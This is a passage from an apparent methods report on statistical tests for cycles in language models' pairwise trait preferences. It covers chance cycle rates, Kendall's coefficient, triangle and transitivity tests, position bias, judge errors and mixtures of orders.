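4. **Run the main round.** Each pair gets 26 trials, 13 in each order, all with different user messages. That makes 11,310 trials, enough to detect a 50-point gap between any two traits chosen in advance. If the pilot puts the judge's error rate at 10%, the number per pair should rise from 26 to about 42.

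5. **Test the ten traits.** In the main round, the lead of one specified trait over the average of the ordinary virtues has a standard error of about 13 points. Testing ten traits at once raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81, so a trait passes if its lead is more than 37 points. A true lead of 48 points gives an 80% chance of passing.

6. **Add repeats for coherence.** Another 74 trials for each of the 45 pairs among the specified traits bring those pairs to 100 each, at a cost of 3,330 trials. These trials should stay out of the ratings. If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, they would give too much weight to how the specified traits fare against each other.

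7. **Run a control.** Six trials per pair with the instruction to choose "randomly" add 2,610. If the specified traits lead by just as much under this wording, their lead in the main round isn't evidence of a choice.

With 26 trials per pair in the main round, the whole plan takes 18,120 trials, fewer than the 25,000 Maiya and colleagues used for a single profile. The developer will need about 36,000 requests, counting both the replies and the judge's verdicts, and time to label 200 replies by hand.

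## Testing whether cycles exceed what chance produces

A language model whose choices follow a single set of strengths will still produce some cycles, because each choice is partly random. Suppose it chooses "methodical" over "gentle" 70% of the time, and "gentle" over "playful" 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, so the language model chooses "methodical" over "playful" 84% of the time.

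With one comparison per pair, these three traits can form a cycle in two ways. "Methodical" can beat "gentle", "gentle" can beat "playful", and "playful" can beat "methodical", with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.076. The reverse cycle has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 0.076, so the total probability of a cycle is about 15%. For a model that chooses at random every time, it is 25%, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles.

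Cycles in the data are therefore no evidence against a single order unless there are more of them than chance would produce.

### What the chance rate depends on

Repeating each comparison and counting the majority winner removes most chance cycles, but only if the model has a preference to find:

| Comparisons per pair | True shares of 70%, 70% and 84% | True shares of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
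| 3 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 21 | under 0.1% | 25% |

The values in the right-hand column never fall, because chance still decides which of two equally attractive traits wins the majority. A list with many near-synonyms will therefore show cycles however often the researcher repeats the comparisons.

The share of cycles expected by chance also depends on the spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points, about 17% of randomly chosen triples will be circular with one comparison per pair. At 300 points, the figure is about 9%. A language model with weaker preferences therefore produces more cycles, even if its choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

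This makes published cycle rates hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when used as judges. Even the highest rate is about what a coherent judge with 70% preferences would produce. The paper also excludes a triple if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, so guessing would give a rate above 25%.

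### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count cycles without checking every triple. It needs a winner for every pair. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one trait beats the other two, and a trait with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total leaves the circular ones. For N traits,

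number of circular triples = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

Suppose five traits win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. They form ten triples. In each triple that is not circular, one trait beats the other two, so counting the pairs of traits that each trait beats gives 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 such triples. The remaining two are circular.

The largest possible number is N(N² − 1)/24 if N is odd and N(N² − 4)/24 if N is even. The coefficient of consistence compares the count with this maximum:

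ζ = 1 − (circular triples / maximum)

ζ is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The five traits have 2 cycles out of a maximum of 5, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

In a long list, no more than about a quarter of all triples can be circular, so the coefficient ζ is roughly 1 − 4r, where r is the circular share. For 144 traits whose ratings have a standard deviation of 150 points, with one comparison per pair, a chooser that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would have a ζ of only about 0.35. A low ζ can therefore result from weak preferences as easily as from contradictory ones.

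The classical test based on the count of circular triples has a similar limitation, because it compares the count with what guessing would produce. If the model guesses, ten traits produce 30 circular triples on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A count of 15 would rule out guessing but wouldn't show whether a single order explains the choices.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, extend the coefficient to studies that don't compare every pair. They take only the triples with results for all three pairs, calculate the share r that are circular, and multiply it by the factor for the full list. If the pairs were chosen at random, this estimate is correct on average. In simulations with 30 items, it stayed close to the true value of 0.86 even when only a fifth of the pairs had results.

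Pokharel and colleagues then used three small open-weight models to prioritize homeless households for housing and patients for emergency care. The circular share stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. In their Bradley-Terry simulations, it fell steeply because nearly all the cycles were among close neighbours, and adding more evenly spaced items put most of them far apart. They interpreted this difference as a departure from the Bradley-Terry model.

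That conclusion doesn't follow, because the shorter lists were random subsets of the longer ones. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full list, so the expected share would be the same at every list length for any chooser, including a perfect Bradley-Terry one.

The Llama model had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings agreed most closely between repeated runs on all four. A model can therefore produce few cycles and still give a ranking that changes when the test is repeated.

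### A cycle that looks like indifference

Suppose a model chooses between each pair of three traits 20 times. "Methodical" beats "playful" 14 to 6, "playful" beats "gentle" 14 to 6, and "gentle" beats "methodical" 14 to 6. Each trait wins 20 of its 40 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit rates all three at 1000. A model that split every pair 10 to 10 would get the same ratings.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Every result is certain, but the Bradley-Terry model wrongly gives each player a 50% chance in every game because it correctly rates them as equal overall.

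Unequal numbers of comparisons can also turn a cycle into a false ranking. If the researcher compares "methodical" with "playful" 40 times instead of 20 and the result is 28 to 12, the fitted ratings are 1028 for "methodical", 1000 for "gentle" and 972 for "playful". "Methodical" leads only because it was compared more often with the trait it beats than with the trait it loses to. Ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would leave the gap between "methodical" and "playful" at 56 points but make it look well established.

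The cycle does show up in how badly the model fits. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which compares observed wins with predicted wins:

deviance = 2 × Σ w_ij × ln(w_ij / predicted w_ij)

As before, w_ij is the number of times trait i beat trait j. In the balanced example, every predicted win count is 10, so each pair contributes 2 × (14 ln 1.4 + 6 ln 0.6) = 3.29, and the total for the three pairs is 9.9.

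Statisticians compare this deviance with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs minus the number of free strengths. Fixing the average leaves two of the three strengths free, so the three pairs give one degree of freedom. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, a deviance of 9.9 or more would occur with a probability of about 0.002.

Ten traits with results for all 45 pairs leave 36 degrees of freedom. The chi-squared distribution is unreliable when most pairs have only two or three comparisons, so a researcher should then use simulation:

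1. Fit the ratings, including the position term, and calculate the deviance.
2. Draw a new winner for every comparison from the fitted probabilities.
3. Refit the ratings to the simulated results and calculate the deviance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of simulated deviances that are at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

A large deviance doesn't prove there is a cycle. The earlier example, with results of 20 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 9, has a deviance of about 38, much larger than in the cycle, yet all three results agree with the order "methodical", "gentle", "playful".

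### The triangle test

A more direct test uses the log-odds. In the Bradley-Terry model these are differences between strengths, which cancel around a circle of three traits:

(s_1 − s_2) + (s_2 − s_3) + (s_3 − s_1) = 0

The three observed log-odds should therefore add up to zero, apart from chance variation. In the 14-to-6 cycle, each is ln(14/6) = 0.847, so they add up to 2.54.

The variance of an observed log-odds is about 1/wins + 1/losses. Here it is 1/14 + 1/6 = 0.238 for each pair and 0.714 for the sum of all three, which gives a standard error of 0.845. The sum is 3.0 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003, close to the result from the deviance. If a pair has no wins or no losses, adding half a win to each side keeps its log-odds finite.

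The earlier worked example, with results of 14 to 6, 14 to 6 and 17 to 3, passes the test. The last result counts as a loss for "playful" when going around the circle, so the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 1.735 = −0.04, very close to the zero that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Weaker cycles take many more comparisons to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a cycle at the 5% level requires about 16 comparisons per pair if the model prefers each trait in the cycle to the next 70% of the time, about 65 if it does so 60% of the time, and about 260 if it does so 55% of the time.

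These figures apply to a triple chosen in advance. Ten traits form 120 triples, and at the 5% level about six of them would fail the triangle test by chance. Dividing the 5% among all 120 raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.53 standard errors, which the 14-to-6 cycle would not reach. With 100 comparisons per pair, a cycle in which each trait is preferred to the next 60% of the time would have slightly less than an even chance of reaching it. The deviance of the whole fit would detect such a cycle only about four times in ten, because it combines the misfit from all 45 pairs.

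### Splitting the log-odds into a ranking and circles

In a list of ten traits, each pair belongs to eight triangles, so one contradictory pair can make all eight look circular. The Hodge decomposition handles all the pairs at once by splitting the table of log-odds into a ranking part, in which the log-odds around every triangle add up to zero, and a circular part, which gives no trait an overall advantage.

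When every pair has a result, a trait's strength in the ranking part is the sum of its log-odds against all the other traits, divided by the number of traits, N. The differences between these strengths make up the ranking part, and the rest of the log-odds make up the circular part. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for "methodical" over "gentle", 1 for "gentle" over "playful", and 0.5 for "methodical" over "playful". The strengths of "methodical", "gentle" and "playful" are then 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

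| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical over gentle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gentle over playful | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Methodical over playful | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The circular part favors "methodical" over "gentle", "gentle" over "playful", and "playful" over "methodical", all by the same amount. The ranking and circular parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 1.5 and 0.75, add up to the original 2.25. A third of the variation is circular, but there is no cycle because "methodical" still beats "playful" 62% of the time.

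Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out when a circular part produces a cycle. For three evenly spaced traits, let a be the ranking step between neighbours and c the strength of the circular part. The choices form a cycle only if c is more than twice a. But once c exceeds half of a, the top trait beats the bottom one less often than each trait beats the one just below it. In the table, a and c are both 0.5, so this happens without a cycle.

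If some pairs have no results, the decomposition can have a third part, which contains cycles of four or more traits that the observed triangles can't account for. This part doesn't arise when every pair has a result.

Noise is a more serious difficulty because random errors fall mostly into the circular part, which has (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 free numbers, compared with N − 1 for the ranking part. If a model had no preferences at all, about 80% of the variation in its log-odds would look circular with ten traits, and about 99% with 144. A large circular part in the raw results is therefore weak evidence that the model's preferences are circular.

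*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) addresses this by estimating both parts together. The method assumes that most of the circular part is close to zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so it shrinks small circles almost to nothing and leaves large ones nearly intact. It also gives the probability that a single order exists, and it can report a ranking in blocks when the data don't support a finer one. Okahara and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on records of dominance contests between animals, where observable differences between the contestants can explain some of the circles.

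An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can get the ranking part wrong. When the results are measurements, such as the margin of victory, and every pair meets equally often, the standard fit recovers the ranking part exactly. With wins and losses it generally doesn't, because the curve relating rating differences to win probabilities isn't straight. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3, and B beats C equally often, while A and C are even. In the ranking part each step is 1 unit of log-odds, or 174 rating points, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives only 116.

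With four or more traits, the same circular part can be written as a sum of triangles in many ways. For instance, the triangle through traits 2, 3 and 4 is also a combination of three triangles that pass through trait 1. Singh and Davidov look for the sum with the fewest triangles, adding one at a time. They prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, their procedure finds the right triangles. For ten traits, this could replace 36 numbers with a statement such as "nearly all the circularity comes from 'methodical', 'playful' and 'gentle'". Their main results are for measured outcomes, so a study with only wins and losses would need many comparisons per pair before using the method on estimated log-odds.

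### Testing strong stochastic transitivity

The deviance and the triangle test both assume that the Bradley-Terry curve correctly converts rating gaps into probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity allows a more general test. If A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then the rate at which A is chosen over C must be at least as high as both of those rates. Any model with one strength per trait and one rising curve for all pairs satisfies this rule, whatever the shape of the curve.

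In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) use the rule to test seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models chose between two of 50 items at a time. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars.

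The test measures how far the choices fall short of the rule and compares this with chance:

1. Calculate each item's average share of wins against all the others, known as its Borda count, and sort the items by it.
2. For each triple in this order, take the larger of the first item's share against the second and the second's share against the third. Subtract the first item's share against the third. If the result is negative, record zero.
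3. Average these shortfalls over all triples. This is the deficit. A triple with shares of 70%, 70% and 60% contributes 0.10.
4. Fit a null model, which describes what a single order would produce. It predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two Borda counts, using a curve that can have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% at a gap of zero.
5. Simulate 1,000 sets of results from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair, and calculate the deficit for each. The p-value is the share of simulated deficits at least as large as the real one.

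The null model is necessary because random variation alone produces shortfalls. If the true shares are all 70%, for example, the third observed share will often be below one of the others.

The observed deficit was larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Differences between prompt wordings or between the two presentation orders could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The deficit still exceeded chance at the 5% significance level in all eight, for every model and task.

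The size of the excess varied widely. The median excess for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas was 0.092, meaning the average shortfall was 9.2 percentage points above the chance level. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, which is too small to matter in practice. The moral dilemmas produced the largest excess in six of the seven models.

One triple from GPT-OSS 20B is a full cycle. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The factual tasks also produced violations, even though cities have a correct order. These violations clustered around particular cities, such as Denver and Louisville.

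The smaller results call for caution because the null model uses Borda counts in place of true strengths, which is accurate only when the strengths are fairly close together. When preferences are strong, even choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly might produce a small excess of cycles. Running the whole procedure on data simulated from a Bradley-Terry fit would show how often it gives a false positive.

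The labels could also produce an apparent violation of transitivity. In the published algorithm, each pair of items gets two random letters and keeps them in all its prompts. If a model favors certain letters, this would shift the results of individual pairs and could look like a violation. Drawing new letters for every prompt would rule out this explanation.

### Breaking the strong rule without a cycle

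Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy they are. This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the random part of each trait's appeal varies by the same amount. If that amount differs between traits, Thurstone's model can violate strong transitivity while keeping a single ordering.

The earlier example of that model is such a case. "Playful" beat "gentle" 63% of the time and "gentle" beat "formal" 92% of the time, so strong transitivity requires "playful" to beat "formal" at least 92% of the time. It did so only 74% of the time, 18 percentage points too few. With enough comparisons, the test would reject a single ordering, even though the order "playful", "gentle", "formal" predicts the more frequent winner of every pair.

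Cattelan lists two weaker rules that help here. Both start from the same condition, that A is chosen over B and B over C at least half the time:

| Rule | How often A must be chosen over C |
|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time |
| Moderate | At least as often as in the less lopsided of the two pairs |
| Strong | At least as often as in the more lopsided of the two pairs |

The playful example satisfies the moderate rule, because 74% is more than 63%. Every version of Thurstone's model with separate spreads also satisfies it. The average gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, while the spread of the difference between A and C is never larger than the spreads for those two pairs combined. The ratio of gap to spread for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios.

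A violation of the moderate rule would also rule out Thurstone's model with separate spreads. A violation of the weak rule is a cycle, apart from exact ties. A researcher who reports results for all three rules can distinguish choices that need a more flexible model from choices that have no single order. A mixture of several orderings might cause either kind of violation, but identifying the cause is a separate problem.

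### Why accurate predictions can hide cycles

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by estimating the probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes, drawn at random from their set of 500, form a cycle. Across the 23 models, this probability fell sharply as scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose, and it was below 1% for the largest. Thurstone's model also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret both trends as evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences.

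The trends support that interpretation, but a cycle rate below 1% partly reflects the choice of outcomes. They include an asteroid impact, a new kayak and a fall in global poverty, which differ so much that a random triple will seldom contain a close choice. Larger models were also more decisive, and stronger preferences reduce chance cycles even if coherence doesn't change. Without a simulated chance rate for each model, it is unclear how much coherence itself lowers the cycle rate.

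*How AI Systems Think About Education* reports an even lower rate. In GPT-5.1's choices between the 144 tutoring scenarios, only 22 of 10,000 random triples (0.22%) were circular. Yet the fitted scale predicted the wrong result for 742 of the 10,296 pairs, about 7%, even on the data used to fit it. About a tenth of the pairs were split 5 to 5, so some of these errors may be ties.

Both figures can be right, because a reversed result creates few cycles if the two scenarios are close in the ranking. If one pair in a perfect order is reversed, each scenario ranked between the two forms a cycle with them, so reversing two neighbours creates none. If the 742 errors were separate reversals with ten scenarios between each pair, they would make about 1.5% of all triples circular, which is seven times the observed rate. So most of the errors must have been ties or close calls.

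Every trait can belong to a cycle even when the cycle rate is low and a single ranking predicts the choices accurately. For example, 30 traits could form ten ranked groups of three, where every trait beats all the traits in lower groups but the three traits within each group form a cycle. The best single ranking gets only one pair wrong in each group, so it predicts 425 of 435 pairs correctly (97.7%). Only ten of the 4,060 triples are circular, about 0.25%.

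The ranking in this example is reliable for traits in different groups and meaningless within a group. A single accuracy figure hides this because 93% of pairs are from different groups. Calculating accuracy separately for pairs with small, medium and large rating gaps would reveal it, as long as the small-gap pairs are repeated enough times to distinguish a cycle from indifference.

### Cycles in trait choices

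There seems to be no published count of cycles in choices between traits. The results for tutoring scenarios are the closest substitute, but those scenarios included deliberately good and bad versions of each principle, which made many choices easy. A trait list that includes "calm", "patient" and "gentle" should produce more close choices, and therefore more cycles, whether or not the model is coherent.

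The existing trait studies have enough data to count circular triples overall. With 10,256 random comparisons, about a quarter of all triples of the 144 traits, or roughly 122,000, have a result for every pair. A researcher with the raw data could run the simulation described above, counting circular triples instead of computing the deviance. For a coherent model whose ratings have a standard deviation of 150 points, about 17% of triples with one comparison per pair should be circular. If a model instead preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 70% probability, it would produce a cycle in 37% of such triples, compared with 25% if it were indifferent.

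The simulated share of cycles will be slightly too low, because errors in the fitted ratings make them more spread out than the true ones. An observed share only a few tenths of a percentage point higher would therefore mean little. A clear excess would show that the ratings leave something out, but it wouldn't identify the traits responsible.

To identify the traits in a cycle, the researcher can pick the triple that looks most cyclic and collect new comparisons for its three pairs. The test has to use only the new comparisons, because the triple stood out in the old ones partly by chance. The ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors then applies. With 65 new comparisons per pair, or 195 in total, the triangle test has an 80% chance of detecting a cycle in which each trait is preferred to the next 60% of the time.

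## Finding out what produces a cycle

A cycle that reappears in new comparisons is probably not due to chance. It could still come from the order of the options, the judge, the mix of user messages, or the way the language model weighs one trait against another. The cause determines what we can conclude about the model, and we can usually identify it with a few well-chosen trials.

### Position bias

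A model may always adopt the trait listed first. If the researcher shows it each pair once, with the two traits in random order, every winner is random and about a quarter of all triples form cycles.

Repeating the comparisons can produce what looks like overwhelming evidence of a cycle. If a script randomly orders each pair once and keeps that order in every repeat, the same triples stay circular, with results of 20 to 0. If the script instead lists every pair alphabetically, the same model produces an alphabetical ranking with no cycles.

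Most models have both a position bias and real preferences. Suppose "methodical" is 200 points ahead of "gentle", and "gentle" is 200 ahead of "playful". With one comparison per pair and no position bias, these traits form a cycle 10% of the time. A position bias of 400 points raises that to 21%.

Showing every pair equally often in both orders tests whether position bias produces a cycle. A model that always takes the first option then splits every pair evenly, so its cycles turn into ties. A model with a single order of preference keeps that order if position only adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. The stronger trait of each pair then wins more than half of a large balanced sample, even if the bias is bigger for some pairs than for others, so a majority cycle that persists in such a sample needs another explanation. Uneven bias can still break strong stochastic transitivity, because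 it pulls the win rates of some pairs closer to 50% than those of others.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles in two judge models that compared chatbots' answers to the same instructions. Even when averaged over both orders of the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on three chatbots were circular for 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% to 8%, highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. For stronger judges, using both orders instead of one random order reduced the inconsistency by 17% to 44%, so position bias was only part of the cause.

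### Errors by the judge

A judge's errors can create a cycle in the recorded results even when the model's choices contain none. Suppose a model chooses "concise" over "gentle" 60% of the time, "gentle" over "casual" 60% of the time, and "concise" over "casual" 69% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. When judging between "concise" and "casual", the judge mistakes 40% of the concise replies for casual ones because short sentences look informal. The recorded share for "concise" in that pair drops to 42%, so "casual" beats "concise" in the record and the three results form a cycle.

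Only a lopsided error can do this, because errors that are equally common in both directions shrink a preference without reversing it.

Birnbaum and Schmidt's *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (2009) separated errors from real cycles in people's choices by giving each choice its own error rate. It estimated each rate from how often people reversed themselves when the same choice came up again. A researcher could estimate a judge's error rate the same way, by having it read each reply twice. If the judge errs independently in 10% of readings, its two verdicts will differ for 18% of replies.

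But if a judge misreads short sentences the same way every time, its labels will still be consistent, so people need to label some replies from the pairs in the cycle. In the example, if people labeled 50 replies as concise, the judge would have called about 20 of them casual.

A more capable judge produces fewer cycles but may not eliminate them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cycles with GPT-4o as the judge than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When judges reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, they became more accurate but produced more cycles, so a low cycle rate is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy.

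### Different messages, different orders

Okahara and colleagues note two common explanations for cycles that aren't errors. The data may mix several consistent orders, or particular pairings may bring different attributes into play. Mixed orders are easy to imagine in a trait study, because the best manner depends on what the user needs:

| User's message | Model's order of preference |
|---|---|
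| Fixing code | methodical, gentle, warm |
| Coping with grief | gentle, warm, methodical |
| Planning a party | warm, methodical, gentle |

Suppose the model always follows these orders and the study has equal numbers of each kind of message. "Methodical" beats "gentle" in the coding and party messages, "gentle" beats "warm" in the coding and grief messages, and "warm" beats "methodical" in the grief and party messages. Each of these preferences holds in two-thirds of the messages, so the pooled results form a cycle.

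This is Condorcet's paradox. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Here the kinds of message take the place of the voters.

One person's choices can also form a cycle this way. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. She always picks the nearest place, but she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

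To check for this, a researcher can sort the comparisons by kind of message and refit the ratings within each kind. In the trait example, the cycle then disappears. The researcher should define the kinds before looking at the results, because trying enough ways of dividing the messages will turn up some that remove the cycle by luck. Each kind also needs enough comparisons to keep chance cycles rare.

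A pooled cycle also depends on the share of each kind of message in the sample. If more than half were coding messages, "methodical" would beat both other traits and the cycle would disappear, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

### A limit on what mixing can produce

Sometimes the researcher doesn't know which feature of the messages matters. The triangle inequality, which Regenwetter and his co-authors use in place of cycle counts, can still show whether mixed orders could explain the results. In any single order, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true. However a model mixes its orders, the three shares must therefore satisfy

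P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The adviser's shares add up to exactly 2. If all three shares are equal, none can exceed two-thirds, so a cycle in which each trait beats the next 80% of the time can't come from mixing alone.

The inequality can also fail without a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. C therefore beats A 30% of the time, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. Someone who always went to the nearest place would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

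Sampling error makes the limit hard to test when the shares are close to two-thirds. In a cycle with three results of 14 to 6, the shares add up to 2.1, just above the limit of 2, but the standard error of the sum is about 0.18, so mixing could still explain the cycle. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 20 comparisons per pair to have an 80% chance of ruling out mixing if the true shares are 80%, and about 400 if they are 70%.

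Results within the limit don't prove that mixing is the cause. A model that followed a fixed cycle in a quarter of its trials and chose at random in the rest would prefer each trait to the next 62.5% of the time, which is within the limit. For up to five traits, if every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture of orders can reproduce the shares. For six or more, the shares must also meet further conditions. Finding the orders requires other methods.

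### Several attributes at once

A cycle can also arise in response to a single message, with no randomness at all. Suppose a model's choices depend on how useful, warm and honest each manner would be:

| Trait | Usefulness | Warmth | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Supportive | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Direct | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The model picks whichever trait scores higher on more attributes. "Supportive" beats "practical" on warmth and honesty, "direct" beats "supportive" on usefulness and honesty, and "practical" beats "direct" on usefulness and warmth.

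This is Condorcet's paradox again, with attributes as the voters, but the whole vote now takes place within each trial. Each trait beats the next 100% of the time, so the three win shares add up to 3. Sorting the comparisons by message won't remove the cycle.

The cycle arises because the model ignores how large each lead is. If it added up each trait's scores, using any fixed weights, every trait would have a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. With equal weights, these three traits would tie at 6.

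To look for this cause, a researcher can repeat the three pairs in both orders with reworded versions of one message, and test whether the sum of the shares exceeds the limit of 2. The researcher can then change which attributes matter. If the prompt asks the model to consider only honesty, the cycle should be replaced by the order "direct", "supportive", "practical".

Predicting new cycles would be stronger evidence. People could score 30 traits on the three attributes, and before running any trials, the researcher could use the scores to predict which other triples should be circular and in which direction. Chance cycles among equally attractive traits would go in either direction equally often.

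### What human choices show

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used such a prediction to produce cycles in people. He expected some people to ignore small differences in one attribute and decide by the other. For example, an employer might choose the more intelligent applicant, but treat a gap of less than three IQ points as noise and hire the more experienced one. Several ignored gaps can add up to one that is too large to ignore, so the employer could choose A over B and B over C for experience, but C over A for intelligence.

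Amos Tversky made five gambles, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who seemed likely to choose in a cycle continued. Each of them then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions.

One student chose each gamble over the one with the next lower prize 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky found five of these results statistically significant. Another student accurately described how he used the rule. When asked whether the rule might lead to circular choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

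Because he selected the participants, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but provides little evidence of how common they are. Regenwetter and colleagues dispute even that they occurred. A majority cycle over five weeks doesn't prove that a student had circular preferences at any moment, since tastes can change between choices. For the student with the 85% reversal, the shares for the $5.00, $4.50 and $4.00 gambles sum to 2.15, but with a standard error of about 0.17 this is compatible with mixing. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that a 1985 correction of the original significance test left only one of the five results significant.

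Their reanalysis covered 107 other data sets, each pooled across many people. Twelve fell outside the limits for mixtures of orders, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

A later review by Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), covered the original gamble experiment and four replications, and found strong evidence against mixtures of consistent orders for about a quarter of the participants. Much of the human evidence therefore fits changing preferences, but a minority of people probably do use a rule that produces real cycles. These gambles were designed to provoke cycles, so an ordinary list of traits might produce fewer.

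### Cycles in 20 language models

Wang and colleagues also counted circular triples in their study of 20 models, which chose between questions and between work tasks. For questions, models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, tended to have lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67. Six other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 for questions and between −0.41 and −0.63 for work tasks.

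Position bias could explain part of this trend. The study randomized the order of the options but did not correct the choices for position bias before counting cycles. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason before answering. The models that could reason had less position bias on both questions and work tasks.

When Wang and colleagues removed the models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. For work tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25.

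These weaker correlations don't prove that position bias caused the trend. Four of the six models removed from the question results were among the six least capable, and narrowing the range of capability weakens a correlation by itself. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is also compatible with any true value from about −0.70 to 0.35.

Preferences also became stronger as capability rose, which would make chance cycles less common. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show all 20 models every pair in both orders, then compare each model's cycle rate with the rate simulated from its own ratings and position bias.

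### What counts as incoherent

Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative. They think it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values, because the choices are "incoherent either way". This makes sense for predicting behavior. A company that lets a model choose between two tasks gets the model's actual choices, including any effect of the order of the tasks, and whoever controls that order can influence the choices.

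Cycles can be weak evidence about a model's character. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish between varying choices and contradictory preferences, and they warn that testing for cycles without allowing people to express indifference "invites artifacts". If a model has no preference between "calm" and "patient", choosing whichever is listed first is a harmless way to break the tie, and the resulting cycles are almost no evidence of what the model values.

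A model's raw cycle rate doesn't always measure how well its preferences fit together. If a model always takes the first option, for example, its cycle rate depends entirely on how the researcher orders the options in each pair.

On Wang and colleagues' view, an excess of raw cycles is enough to call the model's trait choices unreliable in this format, and a published profile should mention it. To say that the model has contradictory preferences among traits, a researcher would also have to show that the cycles persist with balanced orders and correct judgments. A study can report cycle rates for random and balanced orders side by side, with the same number of comparisons per pair and the chance rate for each.

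Some researchers who train models on human preferences treat cycles as real structure to learn. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each response with several numbers instead of one, so that its model can represent cycles. On a test set of cyclic preferences, that model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary rating to the cyclic part. The gain on a general preference benchmark was modest, at 1.23% for one small model.

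Such methods could describe a trait cycle more accurately than a ranking can. But they would fit a judge's consistent misreadings as easily as the model's preferences, so the checks on position and on the judge should come first.

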